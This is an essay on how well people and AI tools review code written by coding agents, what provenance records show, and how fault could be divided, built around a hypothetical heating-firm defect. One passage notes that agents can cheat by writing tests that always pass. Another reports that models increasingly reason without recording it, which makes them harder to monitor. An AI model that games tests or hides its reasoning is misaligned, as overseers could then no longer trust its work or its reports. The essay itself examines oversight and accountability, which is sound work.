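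Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), however, reported lower initial trust in pull requests written by AI. They may be describing themselves accurately, since they are a different group from the Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom use AI to write code. An experienced maintainer such as Kroah-Hartman may well use the Linux kernel's tag to decide how closely to review a patch, but the Microsoft result suggests that a label alone won't get a whole company to do the same.

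### How well people understand code they didn't write

Reviewing code is difficult partly because reviewers have to understand it before they can judge it. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers do two programming tasks, one with AI tools and one without. The median participant completed more than twice as much of the task with AI. Participants then answered technical questions, generated by an OpenAI model, about their own code. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without.

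That is a fairly small loss in exchange for twice the output. But these people had written the requests and watched the code appear minutes earlier, so an approver seeing the change for the first time will probably understand it less well. Many approvers now ask a model to explain it. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review of them. This is sensible when the explanation is right, but if the model misreads the frost rule as the author did, it will give the approver a fluent but wrong explanation of why the boiler should stay off.

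### Who reviews agents' work in real projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in reasonably popular GitHub projects received no review. But many of those projects review very little of anything. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's.

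However, AI tools did much of that reviewing. Among reviewed changes in the shared projects, humans were the only reviewers for 8% of the agents' changes and 25% of the people's. Including changes reviewed by both humans and AI tools, humans helped review about 30% of all changes from agents and 31% of those from people. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's changes.

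*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open repositories of AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it seems to come more from which contributors use AI most heavily than from how reviewers treat AI code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that reviewers approved changes made with AI faster, and with less scrutiny, when the contributor had little ownership of the project than when the contributor was a core member.

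None of these studies shows how many defects got through review. They count recorded reviews, and a reviewer who reads every line and approves without comment leaves the same record as one who approves without reading any of it.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

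| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median lines changed in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. People seem to read a fairly fixed amount of code closely and approve the rest without doing so.

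Reviewers didn't rush AI-written changes through, though. These changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same developers, and drew about 9% more human comments, after adjusting for size.

Surprisingly, the share of changes that were reversions, which undo an earlier change, did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. Both measures should have risen if the thinner reviews had let through a lot of obviously broken code.

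But counting reversions misses many defects. A team reverts a change when it notices a problem quickly and can undo the whole change cleanly. The heating firm merged its defect in the autumn and heard about the pipes in December, by which time other changes depended on the new code. The firm would have corrected the comparison instead, so the defect behind the family's €40,000 loss would appear in data like these only as an ordinary bug fix, made months later and quite possibly by another developer. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability, and that the changes labelled as AI-written may have been safer work to begin with.

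The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall while customers see more failures. At the AI usage of April 2026, each developer's pull requests had grown by a factor of 1.8 and their reversions by a factor of 1.4. The share reverted had fallen by about a fifth, but there were 40% more reversions, and people who depend on the software care about the number. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones written by AI.

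Vendor surveys are much weaker evidence. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes one that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, a debugging company. The survey found that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to debugging and understanding it. That is plausible and fits the evidence from the company above, but Undo also has a commercial interest in the finding.

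### Accepting code without reading it

If people read so little of the code, perhaps they should stop pretending to review it and use tests instead. Robert C. Martin said in July 2026 that he was relying on tests. According to Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, Martin wrote in August that steering the agents took a lot of hard work and all his engineering skill, "even though I barely look at the code". He later retreated from that setup, but that doesn't necessarily mean he has gone back to reading the code.

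*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), a defense of Martin by an engineer who started programming in 1981, describes two sides in the dispute that followed. One side insisted that developers must read every line, and the other thought reading code was a mistake. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that agents produce too much code for anyone to read, so engineers should choose deliberately where automatic constraints can replace reading. The heating firm, for example, might read the frost protection code and rely on tests for the app's menus.

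Seemann compares the question to self-driving cars, which have to be better than human drivers but not perfect. By that standard, Martin's position is more reasonable than it sounds. In the Singapore experiment, reviewers caught a minority of the planted defects by reading the code. One test at 3 °C would catch the heating defect every time, even when reviewers are tired or have many changes to check.

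Willison describes a team at the security company StrongDM that began with the rule "no hand-coded software" and soon had to work out how to tell whether its software worked. Tests written by the agents that wrote the code help only if the agents don't cheat, for instance by writing a test that always passes. The team drew on scenario testing, which checks a program against stories about how people use it. A good scenario for the heating firm would be a family that goes away for two weeks during a cold spell.

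*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that AI-written tests that run and pass still detect faults less well than tests written by people. It also describes an effort at Meta to improve tests with a language model that measurably improved only 11.5% of the groups of tests it targeted. Some of the reports it cites come from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, and Veracode, which sells security testing, so the independent studies should count for more.

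The evidence against reading supports the safety engineers' preference for a written rule and independent tests, but it doesn't show that unread code is safe. With that rule and those tests in place, an approver who read none of the code would have had better grounds for approving it than the two who clicked "approve".

### Whether AI reviewers share the author's blind spots

Many companies now have an AI tool review code that another AI wrote. One developer surveyed by Dorner and colleagues doubted that this could work, because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". The worry is reasonable, but nobody has properly tested it at scale.

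*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude reviewed code written by a model from its own family, and four models from three families took part in the last experiment. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending partly on the model family and partly on how much the reviewer needed to know about the subject. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known points. In all five runs, the reviewer objected to something else and declared the code correct.

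Because each function has only one bug, these experiments can't show whether reviewers share a blind spot or the question is hard. A larger study, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), had several agents review 265 changes that had each introduced a security flaw. The best single agent found 78.1% of the flaws and the agents together found 91.3%, so adding a second or third reviewer helps.

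But the agents' misses overlapped much more than chance would predict. Grok 4.6, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 22%, 25%, 26% and 41% of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed the same one or two flaws out of 265. Every agent, including OpenAI's, missed the same 23. Similar training could explain this, but those flaws may also have been unusually difficult, so that a human expert would miss them too.

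The heating defect is the kind that agents tend to look for. *PROBE* (2026) had agents search whole codebases and found that they reported local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, more often than maintainers fixed them. Even the best setup found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. An AI reviewer would have a good chance of catching the reversed comparison, since most people know that boilers should run when it is cold. But if the agent had written 3 °C where the rule says 5 °C, neither a model nor a person could spot the mistake without seeing the rule.

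AI comments don't necessarily make human reviewers better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. Kamalı and colleagues suspect that automated comments draw people's attention to the easier problems.

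### An experiment that could settle the question

This evidence does not show whether reviewers do worse on AI code than on human code, or only do worse when they have more code to review. If the problem is volume, whoever set the pace shares responsibility for the missed defects, while the tool maker bears more responsibility if AI code is harder to check.

A large company could test whether reviewers catch these defects by planting some in its own queue of real changes and removing them before release. It would randomly vary who wrote the change (a person or an agent, with the same defect planted in both versions), how many changes the reviewer had to read that day (five or 40), and who wrote the tests (the change's author or someone who had seen only the requirement). AI reviewers could check the same changes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes comparing reviewers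 built on the model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one, which would directly measure shared blind spots.

If reviewers catch 40% of defects under one condition and 55% under another, the company needs about 170 planted defects per condition to detect the difference reliably. Defects should also be rare, because people who expect one in every third change will read differently. If one change in 20 has a planted defect, each condition needs roughly 3,400 reviews. Every review counts toward all three comparisons, so about 6,800 reviews would be enough in total, or somewhat more because each person does several. The company that He and colleagues studied handled about 7,000 pull requests in an average month.

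If reviewers caught nearly everything with five changes and a sound set of tests, it would be fair to expect an approver in those conditions to catch a defect like the heating firm's. If they still missed half, no employer could reasonably treat an approval as its main safeguard. Airports already run a similar test by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, both to keep screeners alert and to see who notices. Making reviewers more alert would complicate the experiment. In the Singapore study, participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen which of their earlier solutions had failed. Telling reviewers what they had missed would probably improve their performance during the experiment, so the company should withhold the results until the end.

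## Whether records can show who decided what

Anyone at the heating firm can look up who gave the agent its task, when the reversed comparison entered the code and who approved it. The records don't show that neither approver checked what the boiler does below 5 °C, which best explains why the pipes burst. GitHub shows the same green tick whether or not an approver tried the program at 3 °C. The firm learned about the missing check by interviewing the two approvers, and might not have found out if they had left the company or hired lawyers.

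A provenance record is stored data about where code came from and who or what changed and approved it. Most firms have several kinds without having planned any, and each proves less than people tend to assume.

### What four coding tools record

For *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber archived 121 items in August 2026: the documentation of four coding tools (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), pages about GitHub's own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine events (assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, review, approval, merge and deployment) and looked for five things: who may act, under whose name, who has to check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

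Most providers make the user responsible for evaluating what the tool produces, yet no document in the collection describes stored evidence that a user did so. The tools and the platform record actions, such as a submitted review or a merge, but not whether the user checked the code. By default, for instance, GitHub won't run a project's automated workflows on an agent's pull request until somebody with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but they can click the button without doing so.

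The policy documents don't fill the gap, because none of them mentions any of the nine events in the programming sense. Where the word "approval" occurs, it refers to approval of things like a settlement or a payment method.

GitHub's audit log is a list of actions that an organization's administrators can search. Its entry for a submitted review doesn't record whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it, or what the reviewer looked at, and GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. The pull request page shows who approved a change for as long as the repository exists, so in ordinary cases Farrag and Saber go too far when they conclude that the published record can't show who endorsed a change seven months after it was merged. But they are right that neither the log nor the page records what the approver checked. If someone reads a change carefully and merges it without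 submitting a review, there is no record that they read it.

Farrag and Saber studied documents and didn't observe anyone at work, and it is hard to prove that something is missing from a large set of documents. They originally made eight narrower claims that something was missing, and other readers refuted five by finding passages that the first reading had overlooked. The central finding held up when others read the same pages in full. Farrag and Saber also found no dispute or incident review that had failed for lack of such a record.

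A study by Peralta and colleagues suggests that this gap in the records exists in practice. The researchers examined 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. They found no visible reason for the rejection in 33.1% of the rejected ones, and explicit involvement by a reviewer in only 15.4% of the merged ones.

### Approvals that no person gave

Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms of service, users are responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions and bear the risks of using them. Cursor also offers an agent that evaluates code changes for the customer. The customer describes in advance what a safe change looks like and sets a maximum risk level. The agent estimates each pull request's risk and, according to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, also considers the customer's policy files and the findings of Cursor's other AI reviewers. It approves changes that meet the criteria and withholds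 approval if the risk is too high or an AI reviewer has found something that needs a person's attention.

Farrag and Saber accept that this doesn't have to contradict the terms, since a customer can delegate a task and still be responsible for it. They object that the approval looks the same whether a person or a program judged the change, so nobody can use it to check whether the customer did what the terms require. GitHub's audit log can mark an action as an agent's, but no page they collected shows that it would mark these approvals. The account name may not help either, because an automation in Cursor uses the account of the person who set it up until the team takes it over, and a shared service account after that.

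If the heating firm had used this product, the agent could easily have rated the frost change as low risk, since the mistake was in one short comparison and every test passed. The change might then have been approved under the name of someone who had never seen it.

Other companies sell similar tools. One, described in cubic's *Auto-approval*, submits a GitHub approval without a human reviewer when it rates a change as low-risk and finds no issues. It is off by default, and customers can first run it in a "shadow mode" that submits no real approvals. According to GitHub, every review Copilot writes now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, even where administrators don't let Copilot approve changes. A tired reviewer could approve a change based on that assessment alone, and it would count as a human approval.

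Bots have approved routine changes for years. They typically apply a rule that a person wrote in advance, such as accepting a minor library update if the tests pass, and don't assess what the change does. An investigator can read the rule to see why such a bot approved a change, but to understand an AI agent's approval, the investigator needs whatever the agent recorded about its reasons.

GitHub's documents have a different mismatch. The documentation describes an agent that writes commits, opens pull requests and can't approve or merge its own work, but the AI section of the terms for individual users never uses the word "agent" or "autonomous". It requires users to review, test and validate "output" before using it. The terms for large customers, which GitHub replaced in March 2026, use the word "agent" only for agents that customers build or install themselves. Farrag and Saber found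 no duty to check output in GitHub's three documents for these customers. Sourcegraph's AI terms include such a duty and are only 647 words long, so brevity doesn't explain the difference.

If the heating firm were one of those large customers, it would apparently have made GitHub no express promise to check the frost code, while the lone inventor on an individual account would have. This doesn't free the firm from any other duty, because the search covered only what GitHub wrote down, and other parts of the law can require care whether or not a contract mentions it.

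### What each kind of record proves

Git, the system most teams use to store versions of their code, records two names with every commit, which is a saved set of changes. The author wrote the change, and the committer entered it into the history. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that somebody else sent. Git copies both names from settings on the user's computer without checking them, so a developer can commit under someone else's name, and the names alone are weak evidence of who made a change.

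Records also credit AI inconsistently. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot appears as the author, and the person who gave it the task appears as co-author. Claude Code does roughly the opposite by default, naming the model as a co-author. The heating firm's commit history could therefore credit the same reversed comparison to the agent or to the developer, depending on which tool the developer used.

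Git commits list co-authors in trailers, which are structured lines of text at the end of the commit message that anyone can add, edit or delete. Git's documentation defines how trailers work but doesn't define one for AI, and Claude Code's users can switch off all its attribution. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that the picoclaw project requires contributors to state whether AI wrote all the code and they reviewed it, AI wrote a draft that they changed significantly, or they wrote most of it themselves. This is more useful than a model's name because it indicates what the person did, though it relies on the person's honesty.

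Signed commits provide much stronger evidence. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the commit, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody alters a single character afterwards, the check fails. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the agent now signs every commit it makes, which shows that the commit came from the agent and that nobody has tampered with it. Cursor's cloud agents sign theirs too. A signature doesn't show whether the code is correct, so GitHub would have put a "Verified" badge on the commit with the reversed comparison.

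Audit logs connect actions to accounts. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an entry for an agent's action identifies the person who started it and, if it happened during an agent session, includes the session's ID number. The firm could use the entry to trace the pull request to the developer's conversation with the agent, if it looked within 180 days.

The stored session is the most informative record, because it can contain the prompts, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and its replies. Copilot's commits now link to their session logs. Since July, large customers have been able to stream session data from all versions of Copilot to their own storage, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). They can also request the data as needed, but only for the last 48 hours, so the heating firm would have to set up the stream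 before anything went wrong. GitHub cuts off each streamed record at 1 MB, so the end of a long request full of source files may be missing.

Investigators looking for the agent's first wrong step should read the session log, because a summary may leave that step out. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project under nuclear quality rules that linked session logs to each piece of work. The AI-written summaries of those logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. In response, the team added standing instructions telling the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts.

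Even a complete session log may not fully show who decided what. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of systems that trace what agents do, found none that explains how evidence, tools, memory and messages together shaped an agent's action. A model's stated reasoning is also an incomplete record, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The log also contains nothing about what the approvers checked, because they took no part in the session.

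Supply-chain attestations come from security engineers who worry about attackers slipping bad code into software that others depend on. An attestation is a signed statement about one step in producing the software. Three projects supply most of the machinery:

- in-toto lets each party sign a statement about the step it carried out, so that a customer can check that the expected parties did the expected steps in order.
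- Sigstore lets people sign with an ordinary login instead of guarding a secret key for years, and keeps a public log of the signatures.
- SLSA sets levels that a producer can claim to meet.

SLSA (2025) added a "source track" in November 2025 that covers how people write and review code. At level 1, a team stores its code in a version control system such as Git. At level 2, the platform preserves the history and issues an attestation for each new version. At level 3, it also enforces the organization's own rules, and at level 4, two trusted persons must agree to every change. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval doesn't count toward the two. But an organization may give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception. The examples are simple bots that update libraries or move code between projects. It is unclear how far a firm could extend the exception to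 a coding agent.

The heating firm would have met SLSA's level 4 review requirement, because two humans approved the final version. SLSA mainly aims to stop one insider from sneaking something in, and even two inattentive approvers make that harder. But a customer who sees "level 4" would be wrong to assume that two people tested the frost protection.

### Agent Trace and other new formats

Git can show who last changed a line but not whether a human, an AI or both made the change, as the consultancy Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes an open format for recording this that any tool could use. It is still a request for comments, at version 0.1.0, and Thoughtworks rated it "Assess" in April, which roughly means worth a look but too early to adopt.

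A trace record lists ranges of lines in a file and marks each as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the lines. A hash, a short code computed from the lines, lets a tool recognize them after somebody moves them elsewhere in the file. For the frost change, a record might show that an AI wrote lines 40 to 52 of the frost protection file and link to the developer's session.

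Agent Trace would improve on the two names that Git records, but it has no field for approvals and, by design, does not assess the quality of the code. The rules for storing its records and for handling them when developers combine branches are also still open. The "mixed" category would cause problems in a dispute. If the developer had tidied up the agent's line before submitting it, the record would show that both had worked on it, but not which of them had reversed the comparison.

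*draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a format that combines authorship and a replayable record of the session in one file. *AuditCoder* (2026) creates the record before the code. A planning agent splits the task into parts and gives each a fixed identifier, a statement of what it must do, the origin of its inputs and the checks it must pass. Other agents then write the code for each part, and the system logs every attempt. In an audit of 200 tasks, 97.25% of the final records on average still had something in each of the four main fields.

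An entry can still be wrong. If the planning agent misread the frost rule, the code would repeat the mistake, but a person could catch it in the record before any code was written.

### How often people disclose AI help

Most records of AI authorship depend on somebody choosing to keep them, and few people do. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched public projects for any mention of AI help. Contributors disclosed it in 0.43% of the year's pull requests in the median quantum computing project, and in 4.56% in the median of eight other scientific projects. Actual use is probably far higher, based on Sonar's survey of developers. All eight of the other projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the 11 quantum projects do, so asking may help a little. One enthusiast can also distort the numbers, as in a project where a single maintainer made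 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

Student commits record AI use even less often. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits from three years of a university prototyping course and found no AI co-author trailers, although some students named their AI tools in their project descriptions.

Projects differ on whether AI use must be disclosed. Of the 281 open-source AI policies in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 48.8% require contributors to disclose it, 46.6% give no guidance, and the rest state that contributors don't have to. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed the files of standing instructions that projects keep for coding agents. Among projects with instructions on commit messages, 7.4% forbid the agent to credit AI and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, just under 6% require disclosure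 and 1.9% forbid it. Some of the bans may just be meant to keep the history tidy or free of advertising, as Brauner wanted for the Linux kernel, but they also remove evidence of AI use.

When developers don't record their use of AI, researchers can't reliably detect it afterward. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) rechecked 200 pull requests that a large dataset had classed as human and found visible signs of AI authorship in 5.5%. If a developer uses an agent on their own computer and removes the commit trailer crediting it, nothing in the pull request shows that the agent was used. Searching for the names of AI tools produces the opposite error. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) collected 13,617 commits that mentioned such tools, and only 31% credited AI with any of the work. Most of the others were about something else, such as adding support for Copilot to a product.

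Even in their own work, participants in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) struggled to separate code they had written from code the AI had added, and one wanted a tool that would show which prompt had produced which section. Participants disagreed about whether seeing a colleague's AI conversation would change how they reviewed the resulting code. There is little data on this because few records of such conversations exist. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that the largest dataset of agents' pull requests contains 932,791 pull requests but no session transcripts.

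### A minimal record for the frost change

If disclosure is this patchy, a firm that wants a usable record has to collect it automatically and ask people only for what software can't record. The table shows what the heating firm's record could have looked like, with some invented details.

| Field | Entry for the frost change | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer's full prompt, with name and time. It asks for a rewrite and doesn't state the frost rule | Shows that the agent had to infer the rule |
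| Model and version | The exact model, the version of the tool and its settings | Lets reviewers rerun the task |
| Context supplied | The files and standing instructions the agent read, including the old code | Shows that the right rule was available to the agent |
| Plan and who accepted it | "Keep the boiler off at 5 °C or below." The developer accepted it | The earliest point at which a person could have caught the mistake |
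| Changes made by people | None | Rules out a slip by the developer |
| Tests and who wrote them | Nine tests, all by the same agent in the same session | Shows that nobody had tested the code against the rule |
| What each approver examined | Approver A: the test results. Approver B: A's approval. Each had 40 changes to review that day | Separates an approval from a check |
| Release decision | Who released the update and when, and who decided that the agent's own tests were enough | Names the people above the approvers |
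| Retention period | Ten years after the firm last sells a controller with this code | Keeps the record for as long as someone can sue |

A program can fill in the first six fields, except who accepted the plan if the tool doesn't prompt for that. People have to supply what each approver examined and why the code was released.

If the firm's form has a box labeled "I have reviewed this change", people will tick it as readily as they click "approve". A better question is "What did you try, and what happened?" To answer it well, an approver has to run the program, and anyone who ran it at 3 °C would have seen the boiler stay off. Approver A could still honestly write "looked at the test results" in five seconds, but the person responsible for the release could then see that nobody had tried anything.

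Farrag and Saber mention the objection that reading code leaves no natural trace, so a compulsory record would show that people had complied without showing that they had thought about the code. This is partly right, and an approver could also have an agent write the answer. But a colleague can check a factual statement such as "at 3 °C the boiler came on" by repeating the test, and most people are more reluctant to invent a result than to tick a box.

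The retention period is reasonable given the deadlines for lawsuits. Under the EU's product liability directive, the family has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the manufacturer. Their right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market. If the firm merged the frost change on 1 October 2027, GitHub would delete its audit log entries about the change on about 29 March 2028. The family, whose pipes burst in December 2027, could sue until December 2030.

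No law specifically requires the firm to keep a record like this. The EU's AI Act has logging duties, but they cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Farrag and Saber point out that the Act doesn't classify coding tools as high-risk. The finished frost protection isn't covered either, because it is ordinary code that compares two numbers, not an AI system.

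### Objections to keeping such records

Developers will reasonably object to surveillance. A stored session shows their half-formed ideas, their basic questions and how long they took, and an employer who collects all of it could easily use it to rank people. Some would then switch to private AI accounts, leaving the firm with no record of their sessions and its source code on outside servers. The firm can reduce the problem by keeping only the sessions behind merged changes and opening them only for an incident or a safety check. In Germany, a firm's works council, which represents the employees, has a say in systems that can monitor staff.

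Sessions can also contain personal data about outsiders, such as a customer's name and address in a bug report. Under SLSA's rules for source code, an organization may remove content from its history to meet legal or privacy requirements, but it must document its removal procedure and should log each removal. The heating firm could handle sessions the same way.

Storage is cheap. If a session takes up 5 MB and the firm's agents make 10,000 changes a year, a year's sessions come to 50 GB, which costs little more than a dollar a month at typical cloud prices. The approvers' time is the greater burden. If answering the question about what they tried takes two minutes, an approver who handles 40 changes a day would spend 80 minutes a day on it. The firm could ask it only for safety functions, which might be two of the 40 changes, reducing the time to four minutes.

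Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because a full session may include source code and a business partner's confidential documents. The firm can keep the session on its own computers and put only a hash of it in the permanent record. In a dispute, the firm can show the session to the court, which can protect trade secrets during disclosure. The hash proves that nobody has edited the file since the hash was recorded. It is useless without the session, so the firm has to keep both for the same length of time.

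The firm's lawyers would probably object most strongly that the record, like a frank incident review, could be used as evidence against the firm. The firm takes a risk if it hides existing evidence from the family, but a court can hardly order it to hand over notes that an approver never wrote. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody write them.

The main reply is that the lack of a record can also hurt the firm. If the shopkeeper sued in Germany, the firm would have to prove that it wasn't at fault, and without records it would depend on what two approvers remember about one of 40 changes on a day several years earlier. Records help a firm that tests its safety functions properly, because it can prove that it did. A careless firm may well be better off with nothing in writing, so the firms with the worst habits are unlikely to adopt such records unless customers, insurers or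 regulators insist.

The approvers might want the record even if the firm doesn't. If the firm tried to blame them for the burst pipes, they could use it to show that each of them had 40 changes to review that day and that somebody else had decided the agent's own tests were enough.

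## Whether fault can be divided into shares

Suppose the heating firm has kept complete records, and nobody disputes what the agent wrote or who approved it. Someone at the firm might say that the model was 60% to blame and each approver 20%. Several methods can produce figures like these, and the results can have a precise meaning, though rarely the one the speaker has in mind. A small change in how someone describes the case can also halve a party's share.

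### But-for causes and degrees of responsibility

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The model's error meets this test, because the boiler would have come on if the comparison had been right. Neither approval meets it, because the firm required only one. If approver A had withheld approval, B's approval would still have let the change through, and vice versa. Under this test, neither approver caused the harm, although the change needed at least one approval to reach customers.

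Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this problem by also counting an act as a cause if it would have made the difference after some change to the other facts. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed for that party's act to make the difference. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

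Richard Wright's NESS test is a similar idea from law. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the approach Halpern developed with colleagues. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The model's error and A's approval were sufficient together, but the error alone was not, so A's approval is a cause. Unlike the degree of responsibility, the test only determines whether an act is a cause.

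To calculate degrees of responsibility for the frost change, we take the passing tests as given and assume that the failure needed the model's error and at least one of the two approvals. The model's error scores 1 because removing it alone would have prevented the failure. Removing A's approval would have prevented the failure only if B's were also removed, which is one additional change, so A scores 1/2, and so does B.

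People seem to judge responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A version of the Chockler–Halpern measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how much responsibility participants gave each member. But the three scores in the heating case add up to 2, so they can't be shares of a whole.

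### Six orders of arrival

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what a group gains by cooperating, does produce shares of fault. The calculation starts with nothing having gone wrong and adds the three parties' acts one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the party whose act completes the failure gets all the fault. A party's share is the average of the fault it gets across all the orders.

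| Order of arrival | Who completes the failure |
|---|---|
| Model, A, B | A |
| Model, B, A | B |
| A, model, B | Model |
| A, B, model | Model |
| B, model, A | Model |
| B, A, model | Model |

The model completes the failure in four of the six orders and each approver in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Someone could use this table to defend the claim that the model was 67% to blame.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the method to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In its example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%, so they would still have crashed 12% of the time. Only the remaining 88% is anyone's responsibility.

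If the first vehicle fails to brake, the chance of a crash rises from 12% to 60% when the second brakes, and from 20% to 100% when it doesn't. These increases average 64 percentage points. The same calculation gives 24 points for the second vehicle. The first vehicle gets the larger share because it had better grip, so braking would have done more to prevent the crash. By the same reasoning, an approver who understood boilers would bear a larger share than one who had never worked on them.

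The method is fair in that parties who contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares add up to everything that was avoidable. It gives much less guidance on which parties and alternatives to include. The table shows the heating firm's shares under four descriptions of the case, rounded to whole percentages.

| Description of the case | Model | Each approver | Whoever accepted the agent's own tests |
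|---|---|---|---|
| One approval was enough, and the tests are a given | 67% | 17% | Not counted |
| An approver who saw the mistake would have objected and stopped the merge | 33% | 33% | Not counted |
| One approval was enough, but independent tests would also have stopped the mistake | 42% | 8% | 42% |
| Three people approved, and one approval was enough | 75% | 8% | Not counted |

The second description is probably the most realistic. In the first, an approver's only alternative is to stay silent, but anyone who noticed that the boiler stayed off in frost would surely have told the others. The last row is the strangest, because adding a third careless approver halves the shares of the other two and raises the model's, although the model did nothing different.

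Stricter definitions have the same difficulty. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts someone as responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If two approvers could only withhold approval, neither is responsible, but if either could have stopped the merge by objecting, both are.

### Contribution without duty

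All these numbers measure causal contribution. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, which moral judgments require. The numbers also leave out duty, which Camargo's test for responsibility requires. The first calculation assigns the largest share to a model, which owes the family no duty and has no money.

Chockler and Halpern offer a second measure, the degree of blame, which takes into account what a party knew. It is the party's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it considered possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that one has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0. But if nobody knows who has the live bullet, and each thinks he is as likely as the others to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

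Suppose approver A expected one change in 1,000 to contain a mistake like this and assumed that B would approve it anyway. A's degree of blame for releasing the faulty code is half of 1/1,000, or 0.0005. But lawyers often care about what someone should have known. If A should have tried the program at 3 °C, A should have known about the mistake, and the degree of blame is 0.5. The formula can't be used to decide which number applies, because that depends on how much checking A had a duty to do for the firm on a day with 40 changes to review.

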